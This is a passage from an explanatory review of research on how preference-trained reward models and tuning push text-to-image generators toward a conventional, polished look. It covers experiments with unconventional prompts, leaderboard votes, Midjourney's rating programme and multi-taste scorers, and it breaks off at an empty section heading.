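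Raising a score doesn't always reduce variety. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) optimised images for an aesthetic score at generation time. The 1,125 optimised images had a Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 6.97, compared with 6.42 and 6.61 for two unoptimised sets. One possible reason is that optimising each image from its own starting noise keeps the images different from one another, whereas retraining changes the generator for every prompt at once.

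### Asking for an unconventional image

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generator will depart from popular taste when a user clearly wants it to, which a general measure of variety doesn't show. They used 300 prompts for images that most annotators would rate poorly.

The experiment started with ordinary captions of photographs. Each caption was assigned two to four qualities, such as lighting, colour or emotion, from the labelling guidelines for another reward model, VisionReward. An AI model, Qwen3-VL, then rewrote the caption as a prompt requesting what the guidelines describe as a bad result for those qualities, such as oppressive darkness, clashing colours or melted shapes.

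Ten generators each made one image from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to judge which image better fitted the rewritten prompt, then checked whether scorers given that prompt rated the same image higher. The seven main scorers included two controls not trained on preference labels, CLIP and the similar network BLIP. The researchers also tested the original HPS.

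| Scorer | Chose the image that fitted the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP (untuned) | 97% |
| CLIP (untuned) | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

In the great majority of pairs, the right answer was the image from the rewritten prompt, so a scorer that simply gave ugly pictures higher scores would also have done well. On a second measure that accounts for this, where guessing gives 0.5, BLIP scored 0.89, HPSv2.1 scored 0.53 and HPSv3 scored 0.39, so HPSv3 still did worse than chance.

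BLIP is older and smaller than HPSv3's backbone, so the prompts can't have been too hard for a scorer to interpret. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training led the scorers to prioritize conventional beauty. In their view, the reward models are doing what their developers intended, not malfunctioning.

The order of the scorers suggests that the annotators' instructions may have mattered as much as their taste. HPS and PickScore were trained mostly on judgments by people who were viewing images for their own prompts, whereas HPSv2.1's annotators judged images for other people's prompts and were told to put appearance first. All three scorers are tuned versions of CLIP, so the backbone is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but differences in the datasets' images might.

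### Which generators followed the request

The researchers measured how far each generator moved away from conventional beauty when the prompt asked it to. They calculated the fall in the HPSv3 score, using the ordinary caption for both images. As a second measure, they trained a separate model on VisionReward's labels to rate qualities such as lighting and colour. A larger fall means the generator moved further from the usual look.

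| Generator | Tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score | Fall in quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably some aesthetic tuning | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| SDXL | Base model | 4.0 | 1.14 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 5.2 | 1.31 |
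| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 4.9 | 1.26 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | General preference | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Nano Banana | Not disclosed | 9.4 | 3.26 |

DanceFlux, which is FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO, responded least to requests for unconventional images. For about 64% of the prompts, its unconventional image fitted the request no better than its ordinary image did. On their conference poster, Guo and colleagues also compare DanceFlux with Flux Krea on prompts for critical art about subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. They report that DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished.

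The evidence from the other model families is less consistent. Playground's images changed slightly more than SDXL's, apparently because its ordinary images were better to begin with, but it satisfied the requests significantly less often. Images from Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore stayed closer to the conventional look than the base model's, but the tuned model's success rate was not significantly lower.

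Flux Krea followed the unconventional prompts best in its family, even though its developers had tuned it to their own particular taste. Tuning to a narrow taste therefore doesn't have to make a generator less flexible. But Flux Krea started from an earlier version of FLUX, without the aesthetic tuning that Flux Dev had probably received. Guo and colleagues suggest that this starting point, or lighter tuning, may explain its flexibility. Isolating the effect of the chosen taste would require tuning that earlier version on a general reward model for the same length of time.

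### Angry faces, blurred photographs and paintings

Two further tests don't depend on Qwen3-VL's choice between images. In the first, Guo and colleagues generated pictures expressing happiness and used Nano Banana to change only the emotion. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing a negative emotion and checked whether it scored the matching picture higher than the happy one.

HPSv3 chose correctly 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP was correct 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv2 and ImageReward fell in between, and both were most accurate on sadness.

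A smile may also make a face look more attractive, and several reward models give attractive faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues point out that Guo and colleagues didn't identify which factor biases the scores of faces most. Whichever factor matters most, a scorer that rates a smiling face higher when the prompt asks for an angry one rewards a generator for getting the prompt wrong.

To see whether generators had the same problem, the researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted "happy", "sad", "fearful" or "angry" into each. They used BLIP to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the resulting faces matched the emotion.

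| Generator | Happy | Sad | Fearful | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

DanceFlux was among the best at happy faces and the worst at all three negative emotions. Flux Dev was about equally good at all four, so the additional tuning seems to have created the imbalance.

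For the second test, Guo and colleagues looked for deliberately unconventional photographs in AVA, the collection from the photography contest site. AI models searched for qualities such as motion blur, film grain and extreme exposure, then removed unsuitable results, leaving 2,928 photographs. They wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content.

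The generator Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the content-only caption. HPSv3 then scored the clean picture and the photograph against the full caption. Only the photograph matched the caption's style, but HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale where most images fall between 0 and 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for photographs that imitated damaged or degraded film.

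Some of that gap may come from image quality rather than style. AVA dates from 2012, and many of its photographs are probably smaller or more compressed than a new generated image. Running the same test on AVA's conventional photographs would show how much HPSv3 marks down old photographs in general.

The researchers also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, using AI-written captions. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard, below most recent generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, while polished generated images typically score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so mismatched captions don't explain the low scores.

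These figures are weaker evidence than the photographs. Reward models learn only from comparisons between images for the same prompt, so a painting's score with its own caption is not strictly comparable to a generated image's score with a leaderboard prompt. Scoring each painting against an image generated from the same caption would solve this.

### A pleasing default and an AI judge

A developer could reply that an attractive default is sensible because most people want attractive pictures. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may start from general preferences, and object only when those preferences override an explicit request. Nano Banana's results suggest that one generator can make attractive images by default and still follow explicit requests, since it made the largest change on request and its ordinary images were also of high quality.

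Another reply is that blur and poor lighting are faults, so a good generator should avoid them. The researchers answer that only lack of clarity plausibly counts as a technical fault, and that photographers use even that on purpose. Their answer is convincing for emotion, colour and composition. But many of the test prompts combined several bad qualities chosen at random, and few artists would ask for exactly those combinations. The results show that tuned generators tend not to follow unusual instructions, but they don't quite show that this frustrates artists.

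Guo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to want what the generator gives them. If polished images fill the internet and people used to them label new preference data, the next generator could become narrower still. The study doesn't test this feedback, which would require following the same people's choices over time.

A more technical weakness is that Qwen3-VL both wrote the unconventional prompts and decided which images fitted them, so any peculiarity in how it interprets "oppressive" or "chaotic" would affect both steps. Its judgements agreed with human ratings at 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and GPT-5 chose the same image 85% of the time. Errors of that size could change the order of PickScore and ImageReward, but not the finding that HPSv3 usually chose the wrong image. The tests with edited emotions and real photographs support the same conclusion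 without relying on Qwen3-VL's choices.

### Labels or optimiser

Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. Chen and colleagues and the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attribute it to reward models' preferences for certain styles, compositions and colours. Liu and colleagues consider it an inherent "curse" of this kind of tuning, not only a result of imperfect rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same case for reinforcement learning in general, arguing that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to narrow and that a KL penalty merely opposes it.

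Results with the labels held constant support the second view. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned generators on Pick-a-Pic's second version. With the standard method, Diffusion-DPO, images made from the same prompt became more alike as training continued. Their own method used the same labels but applied a stronger penalty to changes that the original generator is most sensitive to. It preserved more variety, and the difference grew during training. It also used a weaker overall penalty for drift, so the two methods differed in more than one respect.

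Tuning can narrow a generator's output even when the reward uses no preference labels. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned one generator, Janus-Pro, on the same prompts with different rewards. The images converged on different features depending on the reward. HPS led to saturated colours and striking backgrounds. A reward from an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simple scenes built around those objects and also reduced variety.

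The labels must also play some part, because several scorers favoured conventional images in Guo and colleagues' tests before anyone used those scorers to tune a generator. Work on language models suggests how this preference can arise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that annotators tend to prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers. Even a scorer that predicted those choices perfectly would give the typical answer a higher score. Nobody has yet shown the same for images, but it would be consistent with the low scores given to unconventional photographs.

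Guo and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that were tuned with the same optimiser, Flow-GRPO. When prompts asked for images that depart from conventional beauty, the HPSv3 score of the version tuned to follow prompts fell by 4.9, almost as much as the base model's 5.2. The score of the version tuned on PickScore fell by only 2.8. The optimiser alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two versions. But one reward checks objects and the other predicts preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whose preferences were used.

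The tuning rule divides the gap between two images' scores by β, which suggests that narrowing depends on both the labels and the optimiser. If annotators split evenly between the glossy and muted images, the gap is zero, and even a tiny β leaves the original odds unchanged. If they lean slightly towards one, a small enough β can make the other vanish from the model's output.

To separate the effect of raters' taste from the effect of tuning itself, researchers could ask two groups with different tastes to judge the same image pairs under the same instructions. They would train the same reward model separately on each group's labels, then use each trained model to tune a copy of the same generator with the same method, stopping when both copies had drifted equally far from the original. A third run could use a reward model trained on randomly shuffled labels. They would repeat all three runs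 with a second optimiser.

If variety fell about equally in all the runs with one optimiser, including the shuffled one, the optimiser would have caused most of the loss. If the two groups' generators converged on different styles, the labels would have determined which styles survived. Cai and colleagues came closest to this design when they reversed millions of labels, but they were studying the sex of the people shown, not style.

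## What can be observed in products and leaderboards

Outsiders can't retrain most commercial generators the way researchers retrained the open ones, so they have to look for narrowing in leaderboard votes and in the images themselves.

### From Arena votes to the next generator

Arena ranks image generators by its visitors' blind votes. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on the same votes, which visitors cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The researchers then used the reward model to tune FLUX.2-dev, and Arena visitors voted on the tuned version too.

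The tuned version's 69-point lead over the original means it should win about 60% of direct comparisons. But Arena's visitors supplied both the training votes and the test votes. The gain shows that the images moved closer to what these visitors choose, and other people might not prefer them.

Ban and colleagues describe their training data without saying how many people voted, who they were, or whether a few heavy users cast most of the votes. They also don't explain how they decided which voters were careless. A rule based on very fast answers would remove little besides noise, but one based on disagreement with the majority would also remove people with uncommon taste, as the entry tests for paid annotators may have done.

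Some of Arena's visitors evidently write in languages other than English, because the researchers removed non-English prompts from the set they used for tuning. They used a Gemini model to apply this stricter filter, which also removed very short prompts and those that depended on little-known names, leaving 10,000 prompts for training. People writing in other languages could therefore influence the reward model, but the generator was trained only on English prompts. Gemini also classified which names were well known, which may have excluded some regional artists and festivals.

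The researchers ran the same recipe with PickScore, which was built from choices people made on a web app in 2023. Two AI models then compared images from each tuned version with images from the original FLUX. With Gemini as the judge, the version tuned with the Arena votes had a win rate of 66% and the PickScore version 63%. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 57% and 62%. Judged this way, choices by a few thousand early users are still about as useful for tuning as millions of recent votes.

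The number of votes also mattered less than one might expect. In an earlier stage of the recipe, a reward model trained on about 10,000 Arena votes led to a win rate of 54%. About 100,000 votes raised it to 61%, and the full set to 64%. HPD v2's 50 labellers made more than six times as many choices as the 100,000-vote version used. A developer could therefore collect enough votes from a recruited panel whose members are known, instead of relying on whoever visits a website. The win rates come from single training runs, so small differences between them may be chance.

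When the researchers tuned FLUX on the votes alone, its images became more generically decorative and sometimes left out things specified in the prompt. Gemini chose the tuned model's images over the original's only 51% of the time. For another generator, Ideogram 4, it chose the tuned version's images 27% of the time.

Adding rewards for following the prompt helped, but some unwanted behaviours remained. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the tuned FLUX's failures and found two recurring problems. The model sometimes added unrequested garbled text, and it replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. When a prompt asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX kept the storybook style, while the tuned version's image looked more like a photograph.

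This looks like the loss of styles in the tuning experiments, and it happened in a recipe that its developers tested on a live leaderboard. Arena's visitors may often choose the more photographic of two images, which would train the reward model to favour photographs even when the prompt asks for something else. But hardly anyone can want garbled text, so the reward model must also have learned things that don't reflect the voters' taste. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how common the drift was.

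### Whether the leading generators look alike

If many developers tuned towards the same taste, their generators might produce images that are hard to tell apart. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested the four open models that ranked highest on Arena in June 2026: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each model made 4,000 images from the same 1,000 prompts, which were based on the categories of a standard photograph collection. They then trained classifiers to identify which model made an image, and tested them on prompts held out of training.

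| What the classifier received | Correct answers (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 100% |
| Measurements of texture | 99.8% |
| Measurements of colour | 93.3% |
| Measurements of brightness and contrast | 91.3% |
| A map of estimated depth | 87.7% |
| The image shrunk to four pixels | 84.7% |
| A written description of the background | 71.8% |
| A written description of the style | 68.8% |
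| The outlines of the objects | 59.5% |

A classifier could still usually tell which of the four generators had made an image after it was shrunk to four pixels, which preserve little more than overall colour and brightness. The generators clearly don't share one palette. Their layouts may be more alike, since the classifier was least accurate on outlines, but an outline also contains less information than a full image. Qwen-Image produced noticeably larger objects than the others.

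People found the task much harder. Sixty-nine participants each studied nine images from each of two models and then sorted ten new ones. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A one-sentence hint about the differences raised this to 72%.

Commercial models are recognisable too. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that images from 22 open and commercial models formed separate clusters, which let them identify the source about 91% of the time. This is a problem for leaderboards because someone who recognises a favourite model can vote for it whatever the picture looks like.

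These studies show that different generators' images don't look identical, but they could still share a look. A classifier can tell generators apart by a small, consistent difference, even if their images are otherwise similar. To find a shared look, researchers have to compare generated images with pictures made without a generator.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compares photographs of people with images of people from 23 generators. Human raters judged attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. The 614 photographs averaged 3.10, and the images from every generator averaged significantly higher. The smallest difference was 0.34, for Stable Diffusion 3. Automated measures showed no increase for three recent commercial systems, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Image, but the human raters found one for each.

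The generators thus differ from the photographs in the same direction, which is also the direction in which tuning on reward models moved faces in the experiments. However, the result depends on which photographs the researchers chose. Web pictures of people also include many models and celebrities, so a generator could learn to make attractive faces from its training images alone. Rating the same generators' images before and after preference tuning would help separate the effect of tuning from these other causes. The same approach would work for colour, lighting and composition, using photographs and artworks of matching subjects as the reference.

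### Loops of images and captions

Some generators also return to the same few scenes when nobody intervenes. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. SDXL made an image from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran the loop from 100 varied prompts at each of seven settings for how random the descriptions were, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

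Hintze and colleagues grouped the final descriptions from all 700 runs by similarity and found that 12 groups fitted best. The groups included lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night, and the researchers call these images "visual elevator music". One run began with a prime minister poring over documents about a fragile peace deal, moved to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room.

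Describing the result as 12 groups overstates the convergence. Some groups are broad, such as sport and action or domestic scenes and food, and the best number of groups was higher when the researchers analysed each randomness setting separately. Still, 100 deliberately varied starting points led to a much smaller range of scenes.

The study does not isolate the effect of preference data, because none of its comparisons involved the same generator with and without preference tuning. Hintze and colleagues repeated the loop with four generators and four describing models, 40 times for each combination. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. One of the generators was Playground v2's "aesthetic" version, which changed the content about as fast as the others.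 But two generators can drift equally fast towards different scenes.

The instructions probably contributed to the result. The researchers told the describing model to use "vivid, artistic terms", which encourages dramatic descriptions, and the 50-word limit forces it to leave out details in every round. Hintze and colleagues suspect that the recurring scenes come from stock and tourist photography in the training data, but they did not test this. Running the loop with the same generator before and after preference tuning would show whether the tuning changes which scenes recur.

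### Midjourney's default style

Midjourney has a strong house style, a recognisable look that its images take on when the prompt doesn't ask for another. Users can adjust it with a setting that runs from 0 to 1,000. According to Midjourney's help page *Stylize*, the default is 100, and higher values make images more artistic but less faithful to the details of the prompt. In an older version of the page, the company attributes the effect to training that favours "artistic color, composition, and forms".

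Midjourney also offers a mode that turns off what its help page *Raw* describes as its "own creative touch". An older help page, *Style*, describes the mode as applying "less automatic beautification". Someone who types only "a lighthouse" therefore gets a picture in the company's style unless they know how to avoid it.

Users' choices help form that style. Before releasing version 8, Midjourney posted an announcement, *V8 Rating Party!*, asking users to compare pairs of images and pick the one they found more beautiful by their own taste. It deliberately made some images plain or even bad to learn what people wanted from the new version. For another round, it showed images with strongly different aesthetics.

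Midjourney later asked users to choose between larger images in *High-res rating*, ahead of "major aesthetic updates". In *Version 8.2*, the company announced an update meant to look bolder and fresher, and thanked users for the ratings that had made it possible. It also invited users to compare images from all its versions in *Rank images from all time!*, hoping to get more "old MJ magic" into new versions.

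Raters are unlikely to represent the public. Midjourney offers each day's 2,000 most active raters an hour of fast image generation, which they need a subscription to use (*Complete Tasks*). The reward encourages people who already generate many images to rate more. People who dislike Midjourney's look presumably don't subscribe, so the company seldom learns what they prefer.

Midjourney also uses ratings to fill its public Explore page, where other users see images and may imitate them. Some of its users' choices have also influenced other companies' models through HPSv3.

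The company doesn't reveal in these announcements how many people take part, where they live or how it combines their ratings. Its statements establish that users' taste affects the model, but they give no way to measure how much. Researchers could generate images from the same prompts with the style setting at 0, 100 and 1,000, then compare their colour, contrast and variety. They would have to turn off personal profiles, which adapt images to one user's ratings. The comparison would show how strong the default style is, but not whose ratings produced it.

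Taste seems a less likely cause of another form of repetition. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney returned the same images for dissimilar prompts, and that many of these images fused people with plants or animals. Adding style words to the prompts changed how the images looked but not their subject. Raters choosing the more beautiful of two pictures are very unlikely to have favored the same subject every time, so the cause may be how Midjourney handles prompts it can't interpret.

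### What users ask for

*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) analyses more than six million prompts from seven months of activity on CivitAI, an image-generation platform. As the community grew, the prompts became more alike and the images less varied. Users' prompts could therefore make a site's images more alike even if the preferences encoded in the generators stayed the same.

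The interface can affect variety too. Torricelli, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI*, compared the 992 people who used the Pick-a-Pic app in January 2023, its first month, with similarly active users of Stable Diffusion's Discord server in August 2022. On average, each Pick-a-Pic user wrote 8.7 different prompts, and each Stable Diffusion user wrote 58.0.

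Almost all Pick-a-Pic users changed topic less than once in every five prompts, and 26% never did. On the Stable Diffusion server, 63% of users changed topic at least half the time. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter, and their length changed little as users gained experience, while Stable Diffusion users wrote longer prompts over time.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. They treated each click in the Pick-a-Pic app as a resubmission of the same prompt. Stable Diffusion's users had to reword their prompts to see something new, because a repeated prompt returned nearly the same image. Torricelli and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may also have differed in their attitudes to art or prompting.

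The app's users submitted each distinct prompt about nine times on average, counting clicks as submissions, which fits the repetition in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. An interface that makes choosing easy may yield more labels but less variety in the images people compare.

Some people work hard to avoid a generator's defaults. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio observed ten artists using Stable Diffusion 3. The artists thought aloud while they worked, and each could make up to ten images.

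An artist who asked for a picture of an AI researcher kept getting an attractive, polished young white woman who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Another wanted a realistic café owner and got smiling, pretty faces, though the artist said café owners are often tired. A third asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got an anime drawing. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic picture, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

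Other workarounds introduced new stereotypes. When the artist who wanted an image of a female AI researcher specified that the researcher was Japanese, it looked dark outside the office, which the artist connected with a stereotype about overwork. Although the prompt for the café owner included the words "quite tired from her long shift", a blonde owner often smiled, while Gambian and Latin American owners looked serious and focused on their work.

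Before the sessions, the researchers asked the artists to think of a subject that a generator would get wrong, so the sessions show what can go wrong and how much effort a correction takes, but not how often ordinary users have the same trouble. These defaults could come from tuning on a scorer that favours attractive or smiling faces, or from training on many advertisements.

### Other causes of a shared look

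Generators could resemble one another even if their developers used quite different preference labels. Many generators learn from overlapping collections of web images, which contain a lot of shopping and stock photography. People's ratings could still influence the results, because developers often filter those collections by aesthetic score, as they did for the first Stable Diffusion.

Synthetic training data could spread a look from one generator to another. A generator trained on images from an older one may copy their lighting and finish along with their subjects. It would then reflect the taste of the older generator's annotators, even if its own developer collected no preference labels.

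Prompt rewriting could have a similar effect before image generation. The developers of FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 provide official instructions for expanding a user's prompt with a language model, and Ban and colleagues applied these to every prompt before comparing images. If the language model turns "a lighthouse" into a paragraph about golden light and crashing waves, a generator can produce a dramatic picture just by following the prompt. The loop study gives this explanation some support, since the model that wrote the descriptions influenced how the content changed far more than the generator did.

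Safety filters can make a product's images more uniformly pleasant by removing disturbing pictures from the training data or blocking requests for them. De Groote and Riccio cite an audit in which commercial services often blocked prompts about breastfeeding or anorexia, even when the prompts were harmless. Such filters may explain why some subjects are missing, but they don't explain well why images of harmless subjects, such as lighthouses, look glossy.

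Several of these causes probably contribute at once, so a shared look in commercial products is weak evidence about the taste of any particular group of annotators. A company could separate the effects of preference tuning and prompt rewriting by running the same prompts through its generator before and after tuning, with rewriting on and off. It could test the effects of the filters and synthetic data by training smaller versions without them. Outsiders can run some of these tests on open models, but for most commercial products they see only the final image.

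## Trials of other common scores: wider panels, separate criteria, groups and a chosen taste

Developers who don't want a score to depend on whichever users or contractors happened to label the data can change how it is made. Researchers have tried recruiting more widely, scoring different qualities separately, allowing for several kinds of taste, and openly choosing one taste. In each case, many people still share one or a few scores.

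### Votes from 145 countries

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements through mobile apps, has assembled one of the widest panels. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes more than 2 million votes by 144,292 people in 145 countries, or about 15 votes each, compared with roughly 12,900 choices per labeller in HPD v2.

Participants compared images that FLUX.1, DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 had made from 282 prompts. They answered one of three questions: which image they preferred, which looked more plausible, or which better matched the caption. People asked which image they preferred didn't see the prompt, so their votes reflect how the image looked and not how well it followed the prompt.

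The company used questions with obvious answers to check for carelessness, and made people who answered too fast wait five seconds. Neither check required people to share the taste of researchers or artists, whereas the entry tests for ImageReward and HPDv3 may have.

By Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's own figures, Africans were over-represented in the panel, Asians and North Americans were under-represented, and participants were younger than average. Many people chose another category for gender or didn't answer. The two researchers nevertheless conclude that the panel reflects the world's population. A panel recruited through apps also misses everyone who doesn't use those apps, even if each continent has the right share.

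The researchers then combined all the votes into one Bradley-Terry ranking for each question. For preference, FLUX.1 scored 29.86 and Stable Diffusion 21.99. In this version of the formula, a generator's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores, so FLUX.1 would win about 58% of the time. The same result could arise if people everywhere lean slightly towards FLUX.1 or if people in different places have firm and opposite preferences.

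Rapidata knows where its participants live, but the paper gives no rankings by country or region, although there were enough votes to produce them. Each pair of generators received about 117,000 preference votes, so a region with 5% of the votes would have almost 5,900. If the votes were independent, that would be enough to estimate a win rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

Regional rankings would show whether people in different places prefer different generators, but not whether tuning a generator with scorers trained on each region's votes would produce different images. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training scorers on separate pools of annotators and tuning a generator with each. Rapidata can send its questions to particular countries or languages, and it collected its 2 million votes within days, so collecting labels shouldn't be the main obstacle.

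### Separate scores for separate qualities

Another approach keeps the same annotators but asks them about one quality at a time. Zhang and colleagues had the MHP annotators choose between images for aesthetics, detail and prompt match as well as overall. Their scorer, MPS, takes a description of the criterion as an extra input and gives a separate score for each. VisionReward divides the judgement more finely by asking a model a series of narrow questions about the image and adding up the weighted answers.

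Separate scores let a developer see whether an image lost because of a malformed hand or its colours. But most uses of a scorer, such as picking the best of four images, need a single number, so somebody has to decide how much each quality counts.

Suppose a glossy lighthouse scores 8 for aesthetics and 5 for prompt match, and a muted one scores 6 and 8. If aesthetics makes up 70% of the total, the glossy image wins 7.1 to 6.6. If the two qualities count equally, the muted image wins 7 to 6.5. The order changes when the weight on aesthetics falls below 60%, even though each image's separate scores stay the same. HPD v2's instruction to put appearance first was also a choice of weight, expressed in words instead of a number.

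Gao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, set the weights by collecting another round of preferences. They had professionally trained interior designers rate nearly 18,000 AI-generated rooms, each for layout, harmony, lighting or distortion. They trained a model to predict all four ratings, then asked annotators for their overall preference in 750 pairs of images. The combined score is

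score = w₁ × layout + w₂ × harmony + w₃ × lighting + w₄ × distortion

and the researchers chose the four weights that best predicted the overall preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula. More than 50,000 expert ratings went into the separate scores, but the trade-offs between them depend on just 750 pairs. A different set of people could have weighed lighting more heavily and reversed the ranking of many rooms.

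The separate ratings did reveal a difference that a single score would have hidden. Before any training on the designers' ratings, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings for harmony but about zero with those for lighting. Gao and colleagues' own model reached 0.90 and 0.72. The lighting ratings are probably noisier, because most of those images had only one or two ratings, but noise alone can't explain GPT-5's result, since Gao and colleagues' model did much better on the same test.

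However, scoring four qualities separately doesn't help anyone whose idea of harmony differs from the designers'. The designers' guidelines for harmony list "generally unattractive appearance" as a fault, and each image's rating averages different people's judgments. The researchers also replaced extreme ratings with the mean, which they acknowledge may remove some real differences of opinion.

Taylor and colleagues would go further and stop trying to measure aesthetic quality in general. They suggest scores that describe an image without ranking it, such as how photorealistic it is or which visual tradition it belongs to. AVA partly did this in 2012, when its makers grouped photography contests into 14 styles, including motion blur and long exposure. An artist could use such scores to find a generator that suits their work.

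Descriptive scores make the choice of taste visible, but developers would still have to make that choice, for example by deciding how photorealistic a generator's default image should be. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that companies will cooperate, since a company that admits different generators suit different purposes can't easily claim that its own is the best.

### Mixtures of a few tastes

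A scorer can also learn several tastes from the same pool of choices. *PAL*, short for pluralistic alignment (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), starts from the psychologist Clyde Coombs's idea that each person has an ideal and tends to choose whichever of two options is closer to it.

Learning a separate ideal for everyone would take many choices per person. PAL instead learns a small number K of prototype tastes and treats each person as a mixture of them. In the version tested on images, the ideal depends on the prompt, and apart from rescaling, a person's score for an image is

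score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w_K × score_K

Here score₁ is the first prototype's score for the image, and the w's are the person's own weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. All users share the prototypes, so everyone's choices help train them.

If one prototype scores the glossy lighthouse 2 points above the muted one and another scores it 2 points below, a person weighted 75% to the first and 25% to the second has a gap of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point in favour of gloss, and would choose the glossy image about 73% of the time. Someone with equal weights would have no preference. For a new user, the system can start with the average of everyone's weights, then estimate the user's own from a few choices without changing the prototypes.

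To check that PAL can find different tastes, the researchers added colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic and created two artificial groups that each preferred a different filter. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model of a single taste, but real groups are unlikely to be so sharply divided.

The results on the original Pick-a-Pic choices are much closer. On the first version's test set, PAL was right 71.1% of the time and PickScore 71.9%. On the second version's, PAL led by 70.0% to 68.0%, but this second comparison leaves out 58% of the usable test examples because they also appeared in the data used to develop PickScore. PAL took far less computing power to train. It adds a small network to CLIP and runs on one consumer graphics card, whereas Kirstain and colleagues retrained much of CLIP on eight data-centre processors to make PickScore.

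The researchers report that PAL could beat existing scorers with just one prototype, so its lead doesn't show that it found several tastes. They think existing datasets contain little variety because data collected under a strict rubric reflects the rubric's criteria and not the annotators' preferences, and rejecting annotators who disagree makes the data even more uniform.

That explanation suits ImageReward, which had detailed rules and an agreement test, but not Pick-a-Pic, whose users followed no criteria. Chen, Rege and colleagues point out that different users judged the same pair in 12,487 cases in Pick-a-Pic's training set, and agreed in 94.4% of them. This is surprisingly high, given that Kirstain and colleagues' experts matched users' choices only 68% of the time. Some of the users' judgements of the same pair may not be independent, for example if one person used two accounts.

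A single prototype may also be enough because users reveal their taste in their prompts. Someone who likes muted pictures can ask for them, and a scorer that takes the prompt as input then needs no separate information about the person. Testing PAL on prompts the users did not write would remove that clue.

PAL has other limits. In simulations, learning several prototypes from too few choices per person made predictions worse. PAL also requires a record of who made each choice, so it can't use HPD v2. A mixture can't go beyond its prototypes, so if they all favour some kind of photograph, no set of weights describes a person who wants woodcuts. The researchers suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive. They tested only how well PAL predicts choices, so it remains unknown whether people would prefer images selected or tuned with their own mixture.

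### Tuning without a single scale

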